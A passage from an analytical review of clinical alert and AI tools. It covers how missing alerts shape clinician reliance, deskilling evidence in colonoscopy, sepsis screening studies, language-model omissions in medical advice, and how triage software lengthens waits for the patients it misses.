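Clinicians may come to trust the absence of an alert partly because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove this difference by telling participants after every trial whether their answer was correct. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, after a red cue indicating that it was there or a green cue indicating that it was not. When 90% of green cues were correct, students whose red cues were 95% correct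 relied on the green ones, but students whose red cues were 75% correct showed no reliance on them. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red ones.

False alarms can reduce reliance even when people get the same feedback about both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and therefore stop relying on a system as soon as it seems unreliable in any way. The students trusted the cues too little, since they would have done better by following them without looking at the grid.

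The mammography readers of 2004 missed more of the unmarked cancers with their tool than without it, even though it put prompts on most healthy women's images. If they had behaved like the students, so many false alarms would have made them more careful about unmarked images. Differences between the two situations could explain this. In the laboratory, the target was present in half the trials and students learned the truth within seconds. The aid that missed failures was wrong in 44% of the trials where it gave no alert, whereas the tool in the example of 1,000 patients is wrong for about 1.2% of unflagged patients.

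### When reliance is reasonable

A short calculation shows how far the absence of an alert should reassure a clinician. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is not:

$$\text{odds of disease after no alert} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1 - Se}{Sp}$$

The fraction is the share of ill patients who trigger no alert ($1 - Se$) divided by the share of everyone else who trigger none ($Sp$). If 5% of patients are ill, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the fraction is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Multiplying the prior odds by this fraction gives odds of about 0.012 and a risk of 1.2%, the same as the false omission rate in the earlier example.

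The absence of an alert divides every patient's odds of being ill by 4.5, so the remaining risk depends on how likely the patient was to be ill beforehand. If a clinician has good reason to think a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, the risk after no alert is still almost 9%. The 1.2% figure applies only if the clinician has no information about the patient's risk beyond the prevalence.

Radiologists seem too cautious when they estimate these risks explicitly. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* (2022), 28 radiologists saw the prevalence of cancer, the sensitivity and false alarm rate of an imaginary mammography tool, and its result for one woman, but not her mammogram. On average, they overestimated her chance of having cancer by 30 percentage points. They overestimated it even when a tool with 100% sensitivity gave a negative result, which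 meant she could not have cancer.

A conscious underestimate of the risk is therefore unlikely to explain why readers miss unmarked cancers. Their reliance may instead be a habit of attention. However, radiologists judging a real image have much more to go on than four numbers, and they may treat a negative result differently.

The formula can also mislead clinicians who combine the tool's result with their own examination. If they apply it again after examining the patient, they have to assume that the tool is no more likely to miss the ill patients they miss themselves than other ill patients. Suppose a clinician working alone would miss 20 of the 50 ill patients in the example and correctly clear 855 of the 950 others. Of the 875 patients this clinician clears, 20 (2.3%) are ill.

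If the tool's misses are unrelated to the clinician's, the tool will miss 20% of those 20 patients, or four. The risk when neither has found anything is then about 0.5%. But if faint or unusual cases are hard for both, the tool might miss eight of the 20. The risk is then about 1.0%, twice as high, even though the tool's overall sensitivity is still 80%. (Both figures assume that the tool leaves 90% of the healthy patients in this group unflagged.)

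The overlap in the British mammography trial was about this large. The tool missed just over a quarter of the cancers, but those cancers accounted for 58% of the errors readers made without it. If a reader found nothing on an image and the tool gave no correct prompt, the odds of cancer would be roughly double what the formula gives.

The overlap has the opposite effect when the clinician has seen something suspicious. If the tool misses eight of the 20 ill patients whom the clinician would miss, it misses only two of the 30 whom the clinician would catch. The clinician would also suspect 95 healthy patients, and the tool would leave about 86 of them unflagged. So when the clinician is suspicious and the tool gives no alert, only about two patients in 88 are ill. A clinician who drops the suspicion will nearly always be right, but the clinician would have caught those two ill patients without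 the tool, so the harm from relying on it falls on them.

### Why experience corrects one error better than the other

Clinicians usually find out about false alarms quickly, because an alert leads to a check that shows nothing is wrong. After a miss, there may be no such check, so the disease may come to light months later in another hospital, or the patient may die of something else before anyone finds it. Dixon and colleagues point out that even in the laboratory, people can spot a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if at all.

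This can make a tool seem better than it is. Suppose a clinician sees the 1,000 patients in the example over a year and hears about only three of the ten ill patients the tool misses. The tool then appears to have caught 40 of 43 ill patients, a sensitivity of 93%, when its real sensitivity is 80%. The risk among unflagged patients appears to be about 0.3% instead of 1.2%.

Clinicians can discover a miss by examining a patient the tool didn't flag. Those who rely on the tool and stop doing this find fewer misses, which gives them even less reason to start again.

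Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, notice false alarms. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a survey of endoscopists in the US Veterans Health Administration whose hospitals had AI that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Half of respondents said it gave too many false positives, although 77% supported using it. They could not have known from experience how many polyps both they and the AI had missed.

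When people do notice a miss, they may react strongly. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the accuracy of alerts. Such a reaction could be excessive in a clinician, because a tool with 80% sensitivity is bound to miss some patients. It may also be short-lived, because a clinician who went back to checking every unflagged patient in the example would examine about 86 for each one who was ill, and might well give up before finding another miss. The students in Dixon's experiment stayed vigilant, but their aid missed four out of every five failures.

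Frequent false alarms can also lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people who have seen many needless alerts respond to new ones slowly or not at all. The slow responses to correct alerts in Dixon's experiment are a mild laboratory example. Alert fatigue is a loss of compliance, so the patients it directly harms are those the tool flagged.

The effect of frequent false alarms on how clinicians judge patients without a flag is less clear. A tool that flags many patients can look thorough, and clinicians may assume that it would have flagged anything serious. Whether they are right depends on why false alarms are frequent. Suppose someone lowers the tool's threshold, so that sensitivity rises from 80% to 95% and specificity falls from 90% to 60%. If 5% of patients are ill, the risk of illness after no alert falls from 1.2% to 0.4%, and the extra trust is justified. But if the tool is less accurate,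 with 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, that risk rises to 2.1%. Clinicians see many false alarms in both cases and can't easily tell from experience which kind of tool they have.

The radiologists who estimated cancer risks from numbers had the same difficulty. They took the false alarm rate into account when the tool's result was positive but not when it was negative, although it affects the risk in both cases. At 95% sensitivity and 5% prevalence, the risk after a negative result is 0.3% if the false alarm rate is 5%. If the false alarm rate is 95%, the risk stays at 5%, because the tool flags healthy and ill patients equally often.

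False alarms may make clinicians feel safer about unflagged patients, but this remains a conjecture because false alarms reduced reliance in the laboratory experiments. The 2004 mammography study fits the conjecture better than it fits the laboratory results, but it can't confirm the conjecture because it didn't vary the number of false alarms.

### Whether long use weakens the skill to catch misses

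Clinicians who let a tool do much of the searching may gradually get worse at it, a process known as *deskilling*. They would then be less able to catch what the tool misses. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

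*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with or without the AI. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

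This was an observational study. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect most of the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which Budzyń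 and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

The results for colonoscopies with AI are consistent with a change in the patients. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be expected to fall, and the AI could still have added about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looks helpful partly because unaided performance has declined, and that this may have exaggerated its benefits in randomized trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in those trials had used AI before.

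Zhou's main concern is that differences between the patients remain after adjustment. She also notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly allocated to colonoscopy without AI, and that the detection rates were low compared with the US target of 35%.

Even if the decline is real, reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the decline, because the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change in a few months. The same argument counts against deskilling. They also suggest that people who get used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, but it doesn't show whether the effect continues once the AI is off.

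van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, propose that endoscopists move their attention elsewhere. If AI reliably points out polyps, they may watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that endoscopists need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and Romańczyk had told GI & Hepatology News that the decline pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their published reply to the letters, they and a colleague called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

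A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline in how well endoscopists detected adenomas without AI. It followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years after half of its endoscopy rooms had received AI, and analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without. In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

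A stable detection rate can also hide a change in what endoscopists find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that endoscopists found more of the larger adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. But Okumura and colleagues did not assign patients at random, and although they matched the two groups, more patients with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI. In the Polish study, endoscopists showed no sign of overlooking more of the dangerous growths, as the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. But these numbers are small enough that a modest decline could have been missed.

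Much larger studies may not detect deskilling if the AI stays available. Calafiore describes a comparison of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, in which the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. The study didn't report how the endoscopists performed after the AI was taken away. The detection rate could rise even if they had become worse at finding polyps on their own, as long as the AI's additional detections outnumbered the polyps they newly missed. To show whether endoscopists were getting worse at catching the AI's misses, researchers would need to track how often endoscopists found polyps that the AI had not marked.

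## What happens to patients when no alert appears

There is much less evidence about cases that tools miss on hospital wards and in emergency departments than in mammography. A patient's condition can change by the hour, and researchers can't have two doctors treat the same patient, one with an alert and one without. Most of the studies concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients need antibiotics quickly, so many hospitals use software that checks temperature, pulse and other measurements and alerts staff to possible cases.

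### A negative sepsis screen

In 2017 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published the case of a man who died after two doctors held back antibiotics, partly because a screening tool had not flagged him. Cable, Murphy and Martin (2017) comment on the case in *Failed Interpretation of Screening Tool*.

The man was 88 and had had upper back pain for two days. His temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and white blood cell count were normal, as was his lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis. But his blood oxygen was low, at 90%, and he had faint crackles in both lungs. A chest X-ray suggested either fluid in the lungs or early pneumonia.

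The emergency physician thought the man had new heart failure or an unusual pneumonia. She considered antibiotics but held off because he looked well and did not "screen positive" for sepsis under a system the hospital had recently introduced for all emergency patients. The admitting doctor also put off antibiotics, partly because of the negative screen. He prescribed drugs to remove excess fluid and ordered a heart scan for the next morning, so the man was being treated for possible heart failure but not for possible pneumonia.

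Early the next morning, his oxygen level and blood pressure fell and he became delirious. Staff started antibiotics and moved him to intensive care, where he needed a ventilator. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* grew from samples of his blood and sputum, and he died within the next four days.

Cable and colleagues' main criticism is that the doctors treated a negative sepsis screen as a negative screen for infection. Sepsis tools are designed to detect signs that an infection has begun to affect the organs or the whole body, and a patient may have pneumonia for some time before those signs appear. SIRS, a common screen, requires two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. Another, qSOFA, requires two of three: low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. This man had none of these signs when he arrived. Older people often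 have a weak early response to infection, and he had no fever even when he was in septic shock.

The formula in the previous section shows how little a negative screen should have changed the doctors' minds. Suppose they thought pneumonia and heart failure equally likely, and the tool flags 30% of patients with early pneumonia and 10% of those with heart failure. A negative result then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.7/0.9, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%. That is still a strong reason to consider antibiotics. These percentages are invented, but the drop will be small for any tool that rarely flags early pneumonia.

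The tool may not have missed anything. Cable and colleagues call the screen a false negative, and the low oxygen may have been an early sign of sepsis. But if the man had only an infection when he arrived, the screen was correct and the doctors misread it. They might also have acted the same way without the tool. The emergency physician was already reassured by how well he looked, and the normal measurements behind the negative screen might have reassured her anyway. Earlier antibiotics might not have saved him.

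### Longer waits for antibiotics

*Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* (Martin-Rico, Valdivia-Perez and colleagues, 2014) compared waiting times for septic patients with and without an alert at a hospital in Denia, Spain. A rule alerted the responsible clinician when a patient had at least two SIRS signs and one sign of organ failure. The alert also opened a standard set of treatment orders. Over eight months in 2013, the hospital had 5,657 emergency admissions, 178 of them for severe sepsis or septic shock. The rule flagged 80% of the 178 and missed about 35.

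Septic patients who triggered the alert waited a median of 259 minutes from arrival for antibiotics, compared with 417 minutes for those who didn't. Of the patients who didn't trigger it, 35% got adequate antibiotics, compared with 70% of patients who had both an alert and the standard orders.

Martin-Rico and colleagues conclude that the alert shortened the wait from seven hours to four, but the seven-hour figure comes from the patients whom the rule missed. Those patients had fewer abnormal measurements from the start, so they probably looked less ill, and doctors might have treated them later even if the hospital had no alert.

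Doctors may also have suspected an infection before the alert appeared. Some of the signs in the rule, such as white cell count, require blood tests, and doctors tend to order these early when they suspect an infection. Early suspicion could lead to both an alert and prompt antibiotics. The average alert came 167 minutes after arrival, so doctors often had time to form an opinion first.

The table gives three invented sets of waiting times that someone might have found by applying the same rule to the records of septic patients treated before the hospital had the alert. All three are compatible with the later medians of 259 and 417 minutes.

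| Earlier wait, patients the rule would flag | Earlier wait, patients the rule would miss | Effect of introducing the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 259 minutes | 417 minutes | None |
| 417 minutes | 417 minutes | Flagged patients wait 158 minutes less; missed patients wait as long as before |
| 300 minutes | 330 minutes | Flagged patients wait 41 minutes less; missed patients wait 87 minutes more |

The missing alert delays treatment only in the last row. The useful comparison is therefore between septic patients whom the rule misses after the alert comes into use and similar patients whom it would have missed before. Data from a second hospital without an alert would help separate the alert's effect from other changes over the same period. For example, when hospitals introduce an alert, they often also train staff to recognize sepsis, and the training could speed up treatment for unflagged patients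 enough to hide any harm from relying on the alert.

*Sepsis electronic surveillance and clinical outcomes* (2014) compared the 178 septic patients in Denia with 408 from the 28 months before the alert was introduced. After a two-month transition, the risk of death was 36% lower than before the alert (95% confidence interval 3% to 57%). But the paper reported only a combined result for flagged and unflagged patients. If the rule would also have missed a fifth of the earlier patients, about 80 of them could be compared with the 35 it missed later, perhaps enough to reveal a very large delay but not a modest one.

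Even the fall in mortality may partly reflect a change in which patients were diagnosed with sepsis. Septic patients made up 2.2% of urgent admissions before the alert and 3.1% afterwards. The increase was not statistically significant in the adjusted analysis, but if staff had started to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among septic patients would have fallen without any patient doing better.

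### What happens when an alert stays silent

A randomized trial at a US teaching hospital came closer to creating misses on purpose. When a ward patient met the criteria for severe sepsis, the software randomly either texted staff (595 patients) or recorded the alert without notifying them (528 patients). Within three hours, clinicians had ordered new antibiotics for 35% of patients whose alerts were texted and 37% of those whose alerts were only recorded. Rates of death and transfer to intensive care were also similar.

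Every patient in this trial had triggered the alert, so the trial provides no direct evidence about patients who never trigger one. The silent group resembles patients the tool misses in that clinicians who were used to getting alerts got none. But patients in the silent group had several abnormal measurements that staff could see for themselves, while patients the rule misses have fewer. About two-thirds of the patients in each group were already on antibiotics when they met the criteria. The hospital also stopped randomizing at 1,123 patients instead of the planned 3,000, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

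Even a clear difference between the groups would have been ambiguous. If patients with silent alerts had done worse, the live alerts could have helped the other group, or the silent alerts could have led to harm because staff had stopped checking for themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a third group of patients, on wards with no alert system.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* has the same problem, because all the patients it compared were on wards that used the alert. The study, set in four medical units at Stanford Hospital, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients whose risk scores were just below the alert threshold with those just above it. These patients are about equally ill, so the design avoids the main weakness of the Denia comparison.

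Patients just below the threshold are a small and unusual share of the patients such a tool misses. According to the Stanford study, the hospital chose a threshold of 65 out of 100 after a validation study found that precision and recall were both 20% there. A recall of 20% means the tool gave no advance warning of about four in five deteriorations. Many of the missed patients may have scored well below 65, and a comparison at the threshold can't show how clinicians treated them.

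### How many misses clinicians catch

Clinicians catch many of the cases a tool misses. Shetty, Murphy and colleagues studied 118,178 adults who came to five emergency departments in Western Sydney, of whom 1,546 had sepsis. The electronic alert had a sensitivity of 71.2%, so it caught about 1,100 of them and missed about 445. Clinicians flagged 232 of the missed patients, slightly more than half. Together, the alert and clinicians identified about 86% of the patients with sepsis.

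This is good evidence that staff don't simply wait for the alert. But it doesn't rule out reliance on it, because the study didn't compare them with clinicians working without one. The alert led staff to overlook about 57 of the 445 patients if they would have recognized 65% without it, but none if they would have recognized 52%. The flags are also an imperfect measure of care, since a doctor can give antibiotics without flagging a patient or flag the patient hours late. Shetty and colleagues recommend using alerts to supplement clinicians' judgment until more reliable algorithms are available.

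Clinicians can also miss patients whom the tool has flagged. In *Analysis of Missed Sepsis Patients in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, Souganidis, Abbadessa and colleagues (2022) identified 53 children with severe sepsis who needed intensive care within a day but had not received the hospital's standard sepsis treatment in the emergency department. Of these, 41 had triggered the alert. In 13 of those cases, the team had met and decided that the treatment wasn't needed. The other 28 had no recorded response to the alert.

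Most of these cases were failures of compliance. The tool and the staff both missed only 12 of the 53 children, but we can't tell how often clinicians caught the tool's misses without knowing how many septic children it missed in total. If it missed 200, clinicians caught nearly all of them, and if it missed 15, they caught very few. The study does show how much a clinician's miss can matter. Compared with 919 children who received the standard treatment, the 53 were 60% less likely to get timely antibiotics and about four times as likely to need drugs to support their circulation.

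### Deaths among all patients

Deaths have fallen on average in hospitals that introduced sepsis alerts, whereas they might have risen if alerts caused widespread harm to unflagged patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial, and ten of the systems relied on people to raise the alert, for example with an announcement in the department.

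As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, overall outcomes can improve while the patients whom the tool misses do worse. Suppose a tool flags 80% of septic patients and reduces their mortality from 20% to 15%. The patients it misses are less ill to begin with, but their mortality rises from 10% to 14% because staff rely on the tool. Overall mortality still falls from 18% to 14.8%, a reduction of about 18%. A result like the one Kim and colleagues found is therefore compatible with serious harm to a minority of patients.

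Some of the studies in the review followed only patients who had triggered an alert, so they left out the minority of septic patients whom the systems missed. Other studies followed everyone diagnosed with sepsis. Combining both kinds of study gives a reasonable estimate of how alert systems affect septic patients in general, but not of how they affect the patients they miss.

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) included patients whether or not an alert had fired. It examined deaths among 607,980 patients with diagnosis codes for bacterial infections that can lead to sepsis. They were treated at three English hospital trusts, one of which used a paper screening tool. At one trust, the odds of death fell by 14% when the digital alert was introduced (95% confidence interval 5% to 21%), after adjustment for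 earlier trends and differences between patients. There was no clear overall change at the other two, although mortality fell among older patients. There was no similar fall among patients with bleeding in the upper gut, a comparison group that a sepsis tool shouldn't affect.

These results combine flagged and unflagged patients, so they include any harm from reliance on alerts. At the trust where overall mortality fell, the benefits seem to have outweighed that harm. But the combined figures don't show how the unflagged patients fared.

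Honeyford and colleagues also interviewed 22 health professionals, who described alerts as one "piece of the puzzle" and no substitute for clinical judgment. Their accounts are somewhat reassuring, but people may not notice when they have relaxed their own checks. The researchers acknowledge that the sample lacked junior doctors, who have less experience to rely on when an alert doesn't appear.

The strongest evidence of an overall benefit comes from a trial, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, that randomized whole hospital units. It tested a warning system based on nurses' records in 74 units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. These figures cover patients with and without a warning, so any harm to unflagged patients was too small to cancel the benefit to the rest.

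Another large study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, concerned only high-risk patients. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that in-hospital deaths among 23,132 such patients at 11 US hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score as in the Stanford study, to alert rapid response teams. These results don't show what happened to patients whose scores stayed low before they deteriorated.

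Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the lower mortality at these hospitals to the combined effect of staff education, greater awareness and automated notifications. The education may have helped staff recognize illness in patients the software didn't flag, but it may also have made them more confident in a low score. Only a study that followed unflagged patients could determine which effect was larger.

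### Drug orders without a warning

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, described earlier, students also worked through some scenarios without software checks, a comparison that the hospital studies lack. A pharmacist assessed the nine scenarios and rated one prescribing error potentially lethal and five others serious.

Lyell and colleagues tested whether students would rely on the software more when they had more information to handle or were interrupted, and found no sign that they did. The missing alert raised the share of errors students missed by about 33 percentage points in short scenarios, 27 in long ones and 25 in short ones with an interruption. But this was a weak test of busy conditions, because the long scenarios were hardly more difficult than the short ones even without software, and students could see their half-finished order on the screen after an interruption.

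How much people rely on software may depend on what they expect it to check. Students missed dangerous drug interactions 28 times without software checks and 60 times when the software failed to warn them, in a similar number of scenarios. For wrong doses, the count rose only from 55 to 72. Many prescribing systems check for interactions, and students may have assumed that this one did too, since nobody had told them which errors it covered. But Lyell and colleagues did not test the difference between error types, and students may have missed so many wrong doses unaided that the count had little room to rise.

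False alarms in the same scenarios had an even larger effect. Students left out a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% without software checks. This rise of about 57 percentage points was twice the rise in missed errors. Some students looked up the drug, found no reason for the warning and overrode it.

It isn't known how often this happens to practicing clinicians. They have more experience than the students but less time, and their system's alerts may have silently stopped working. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, medical and non-medical prescribers themselves raised the possibility of over-reliance on electronic systems. Their comments show that the concern exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show how many errors result.

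### Advice that leaves something out

Doctors now also get advice from language models, AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose. A miss here is an answer that leaves out a recommendation it should have included. The omission may be especially hard to notice because the rest of the answer can be correct and useful.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested this kind of advice on 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model made an omission if it left out an action that the physicians considered appropriate. Across 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

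Another test of language models, *IatroBench* (2026), also found more harm from omission than from commission. On a scale scored by a language model, where higher means more harm, six models' averages ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omission, and none exceeded 0.61 for commission.

These results cover only what the models wrote, and a doctor might well have supplied what was missing. Wu and colleagues caution that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which some doctors would arrange without advice. The models did much better than a plan of doing nothing, which would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

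Wu and colleagues also asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better on average when physicians had access to AI. Yet the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations, which is a failure of compliance. They also thought of appropriate actions that were missing from its output. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's.

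So the physicians were not just copying the advice, but they may still have been less likely to think of an action when GPT-5.4 left it out. To test this, researchers could compare how often physicians with and without AI included each appropriate action that GPT-5.4 omitted. The existing data might allow a rough comparison, although they include only about two plans per case in each condition, and GPT-5.4's answers depended partly on what each physician asked. A better experiment would give one group of physicians complete advice, a second group the same advice with one important recommendation removed at random, and a third group no advice.

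## How a missed patient waits longer and gets fewer readings

A tool can also harm the patients it misses by changing how a department organizes its work, even if every clinician is as careful as before. Many hospitals use software to decide which scans radiologists read first, so a missed patient may wait longer. In some screening programmes, software decides how many people read a mammogram, and a missed patient may not get a second reading.

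### How triage reorders a queue

Without triage, a radiologist usually reads images in the order they arrive. Triage software puts flagged images ahead of the rest but doesn't give the radiologist more time, so unflagged patients wait longer, including those whose condition the tool missed.

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate these gains and losses. Their simplest model has one radiologist, whose average reading time is the same for images with and without disease. Images arrive at random. If a flagged image arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist switches to the flagged image and resumes the other later.

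The model uses the following quantities:

- $\lambda$ is the average number of images that arrive per hour.
- $\mu$ is the average number of images the radiologist can read per hour.
- $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ is the traffic intensity, the share of the time that the radiologist is busy.
- $\rho_+$ is the share of the time that the radiologist spends on flagged images.

The last of these depends on prevalence ($p$) and on the tool's sensitivity and specificity:

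$$\rho_+ = \big[\,p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)\,\big]\,\rho$$

The bracket is the share of all images that the tool flags, correctly or not. The mean waits for flagged and unflagged images are then

$$W_+ = \frac{\rho_+}{\mu(1-\rho_+)} \qquad\qquad W_- = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho)} - \frac{1}{\mu}$$

Thompson and colleagues calculate the wait for unflagged images numerically, with a method that also works for more complicated departments. For this simplest case, standard queueing theory gives the exact formula above. Flagged images wait only for each other, so $W_+$ is the usual formula for a queue of flagged images alone. $W_-$ includes any time when the radiologist has put an unflagged image aside to read a flagged one.

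Suppose a radiologist can read 10 images an hour and 8 arrive, so $\rho$ is 0.8. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the average wait is 24 minutes. Now suppose that 10% of patients are ill and the hospital introduces a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 18% of images, half of them false alarms, so $\rho_+$ is 0.144. Flagged patients wait about 1 minute on average, and the patients the tool missed wait 29 minutes.

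| Order of reading | Mean wait, flagged patients | Mean wait, missed patients | Mean wait, all ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Triage, 90% specificity | 1 minute | 29 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Triage, 60% specificity | 3 minutes | 41 minutes | 7 minutes |

In every row, the average wait over all patients, healthy and ill, is still 24 minutes. With 90% specificity, for example, 18% of patients wait 1 minute and 82% wait 29, which averages to 24. False alarms therefore make missed patients wait longer without helping anyone who is ill. If the tool raised no false alarms, missed patients would wait about 26 minutes. At 60% specificity they wait 41 minutes, which is 17 more than the average, and false alarms account for about 15 of those 17 minutes.

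Sensitivity has much less effect on how long each missed patient waits. If it fell from 90% to 70%, with specificity still at 90%, the tool would miss three times as many patients, but they would wait about 28 minutes instead of 29 because the tool would flag slightly fewer images.

The delay also grows quickly as the department gets busier. With 3 arrivals an hour, a missed patient waits about half a minute longer than without triage. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, triage raises a missed patient's wait from 114 minutes to 139, while flagged patients still wait only about a minute. So a miss causes the longest delay in the departments that gain most from triage. Whether the radiologist interrupts a reading for a flagged image matters less. If the radiologist always finishes the current image first, flagged patients wait nearly 6 minutes and missed patients 28.

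Thompson and colleagues rate a tool by how much it changes the mean wait of all ill patients, flagged or missed. This is a sensible measure of total benefit but a poor guide to how missed patients fare. In the simplest model, any tool that does better than chance shortens this mean wait. A tool with 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity would cut it from 24 minutes to 19, even though the 70% of ill patients it missed would wait longer than before.

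In one of the paper's own examples, readings take ten minutes, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and the tool has 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Ill patients wait about 36 minutes less on average. By the formulas above, the one in 20 whom the tool misses waits about 50 minutes instead of 40. (The paper also mentions a saving of about an hour in almost the same conditions. That can't be right, since the whole wait without triage is only 40 minutes.)

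A few minutes matter in some conditions, such as strokes caused by a blocked large artery in the brain. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of these strokes in which treatment 15 minutes earlier left 3.9% of patients with less disability. If the effect is proportional to time, the 23 minutes gained by flagged patients in the first example would help about 6% of them, and the 5 minutes lost by missed patients would harm about 1%. Since the tool flags nine ill patients for each one it misses, triage does far more good than harm in this example.

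### Longest waits in a simulated hospital

An average can hide a few very long waits, which are the most dangerous for a patient with an unreported collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined both the mean and the longest wait in a simulation of the university hospital in Hamburg. They based X-ray arrival and reporting times on 1,408 real examinations, and the frequency of eight findings on a sample of 600. The simulated AI checked each X-ray for all eight findings and prioritized it by the most urgent one it detected. Pneumothorax was the most urgent, and about 4% of patients had it.

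The researchers ran about a million X-rays through the simulation under several settings. In one, the AI raised false alarms on 5% of the X-rays without a given finding and missed 18% of pneumothoraces. In another, they lowered its thresholds until it missed only 5% of each finding, which raised the false alarm rate for pneumothorax to 20%. They also tried capping the waiting time by moving any X-ray that had waited too long to the front of the worklist. The times below run from the X-ray to the finished report.

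| Order of reading | Pneumothorax, mean | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-rays, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes | 80.2 minutes |
| AI with few false alarms | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 113.9 minutes |
| AI with few misses | 36.7 minutes | 1,293 minutes | 101.8 minutes |
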